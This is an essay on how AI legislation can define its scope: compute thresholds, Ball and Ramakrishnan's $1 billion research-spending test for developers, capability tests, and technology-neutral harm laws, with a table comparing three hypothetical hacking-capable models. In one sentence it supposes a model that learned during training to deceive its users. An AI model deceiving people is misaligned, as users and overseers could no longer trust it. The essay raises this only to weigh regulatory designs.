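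In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. The Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly as ordinary computers became faster. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were, in Bullock and colleagues' words, "ineffective at best".

Bullock and colleagues also describe a definition that would partly update itself. Under US toxic substances law, a chemical is "new" if it isn't on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. Lawmakers could similarly treat an advanced AI model as "frontier" until officials understood its abilities and risks, though someone would have to decide how much understanding was enough.

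### Defining the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose placing duties on large AI developers. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare developers to banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug manufacturer's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it has left the factory.

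With this approach, nobody has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. A developer could report regularly on major new abilities in any of its models. The rules could also cover how developers protect secret algorithms and vet staff, which has little to do with any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the threshold to need fewer updates, because the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models.

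Research spending is also a better guide than revenue to what a company is building, because a spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales yet.

The sample text still contains a capability term, because the research must be aimed at models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company that spent $1.2 billion on AI, including $300 million on recommendation systems, could argue that the $300 million didn't count and that it was therefore below the threshold. This would matter only to companies near the threshold, and most leading developers spend far more.

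Companies could also split their spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, such as the common-control tests in banking law. The sample text has no such rule, but drafters could borrow SB 53's definition of "affiliate" (reproduced by Counsel Stack), which includes indirect control.

A more serious objection is that a small developer may build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer. Separate rules might work for a manageable group of smaller firms, such as those whose models pose biological risks. They think restricting possession of powerful models would threaten personal liberty, so they put more weight on making critical infrastructure resilient. The objection already matters in practice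 because open models are only about half a year behind closed ones in cyber abilities.

A 2026 Lawfare article discusses a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers, subject to appeal to a supervising agency and then a federal court. The organisation could probably revise technical rules faster than Congress, but legislators would still have to define who must join.

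### Defining the model by tested abilities

A law could instead cover any model with a dangerous ability, whatever its training cost. An amendment filed with the US House of Representatives (2026) in June, for example, refers to AI that could "substantially facilitate" the development or use of an "offensive cyber weapon". "Substantially" would be hard to apply, because a model that explains known software flaws may help a beginner a great deal but an expert hardly at all.

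Testers can generally measure dangerous abilities only after training, so a definition based on those tests can control a model's release but not how the developer protects it during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Legislators could make testing compulsory, but they would then need another definition to decide who had to test.

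The Commission's power to designate smaller general-purpose models works in a similar way. The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to such models now has a chair and vice-chair, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). But the Commission gave the criteria for designation a lower priority in 2026, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Until it settles them, a small developer can't tell how strong the evidence would have to be for the Commission to designate its model.

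### Targeting the harm

Legislators can also leave a model's abilities out of the law. Sexton cites the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent. A court can convict someone under it without deciding how capable the image generator was.

Neutral wording can also last longer. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 federal bill, covered AI under the broader category of "automated decision systems". Adams and colleagues point out that it needed no update when generative AI arrived, whereas the OECD revised its definition of an AI system.

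But rules based on how a model is used can also be vague. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, on AI decisions with a "material impact" on access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that an employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed a risk management plan, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They also doubt that rules on use can deal with a model that learned during training to deceive people, since its users can rarely detect this.

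### One hazard under each design

Suppose three text models are equally good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in common software, and would greatly help an attacker. A large laboratory trained the first with 3 × 10^26 operations, spends $5 billion a year on research and sells access to the model. A small company distilled the second with 5 × 10^24 operations in all and spends $30 million a year. A third company trained its model with 6 × 10^25 operations, spends $400 million a year and published the weights.

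In the table, "covered" means that the law's duties on severe risks apply, and "spending test" means Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion.

| Design | Large laboratory | Small company, distilled model | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, threshold of 10^25 | Covered before training | Only if designated | Covered before training |
| EU, if raised to 10^26 | Covered before training | Only if designated | Only if designated |
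| California, 10^26 | Covered before training | Not covered | Not covered |
| Spending test | Covered before training | Not covered | Not covered |
| Tested hacking ability | Covered after a test | Covered after a test | Covered after a test |
| Technology-neutral law | Mostly after an attack | Mostly after an attack | Mostly after an attack |

A definition maintained by CAISI would give the same results as the row on tested ability, provided that its tests included hacking.

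The choice of design matters a great deal for the small company and least for the large laboratory, which officials are most likely to be watching already. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that smaller variants of a general-purpose model still count as general-purpose under the EU's guidelines. But that classification alone brings only the lower-tier duties, which would do little to prevent hacking. Only a capability test or designation would put the small company under stricter duties before an attack, and someone would first have to notice its model among many others.

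Under technology-neutral law, prosecutors could charge whoever used the model to break into a computer. Victims might also sue the developer, since American tort law already includes a general duty of reasonable care. They would have to show that the developer was careless and that the model made a difference to the attack. Even if they won, a small developer might be unable to pay the damages.

Timing matters most for open-weight models, because a test after release comes too late: the copies cannot be recalled, and whoever misuses one may be anonymous or abroad. The EU's present threshold helps because developers of models above it must assess the risks before publishing the weights. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove that duty for models below the new figure unless the Commission designated them in time. Erben and colleagues rely on designation to catch what a higher threshold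 would miss, so the Commission should settle its criteria for designation before it raises the threshold.
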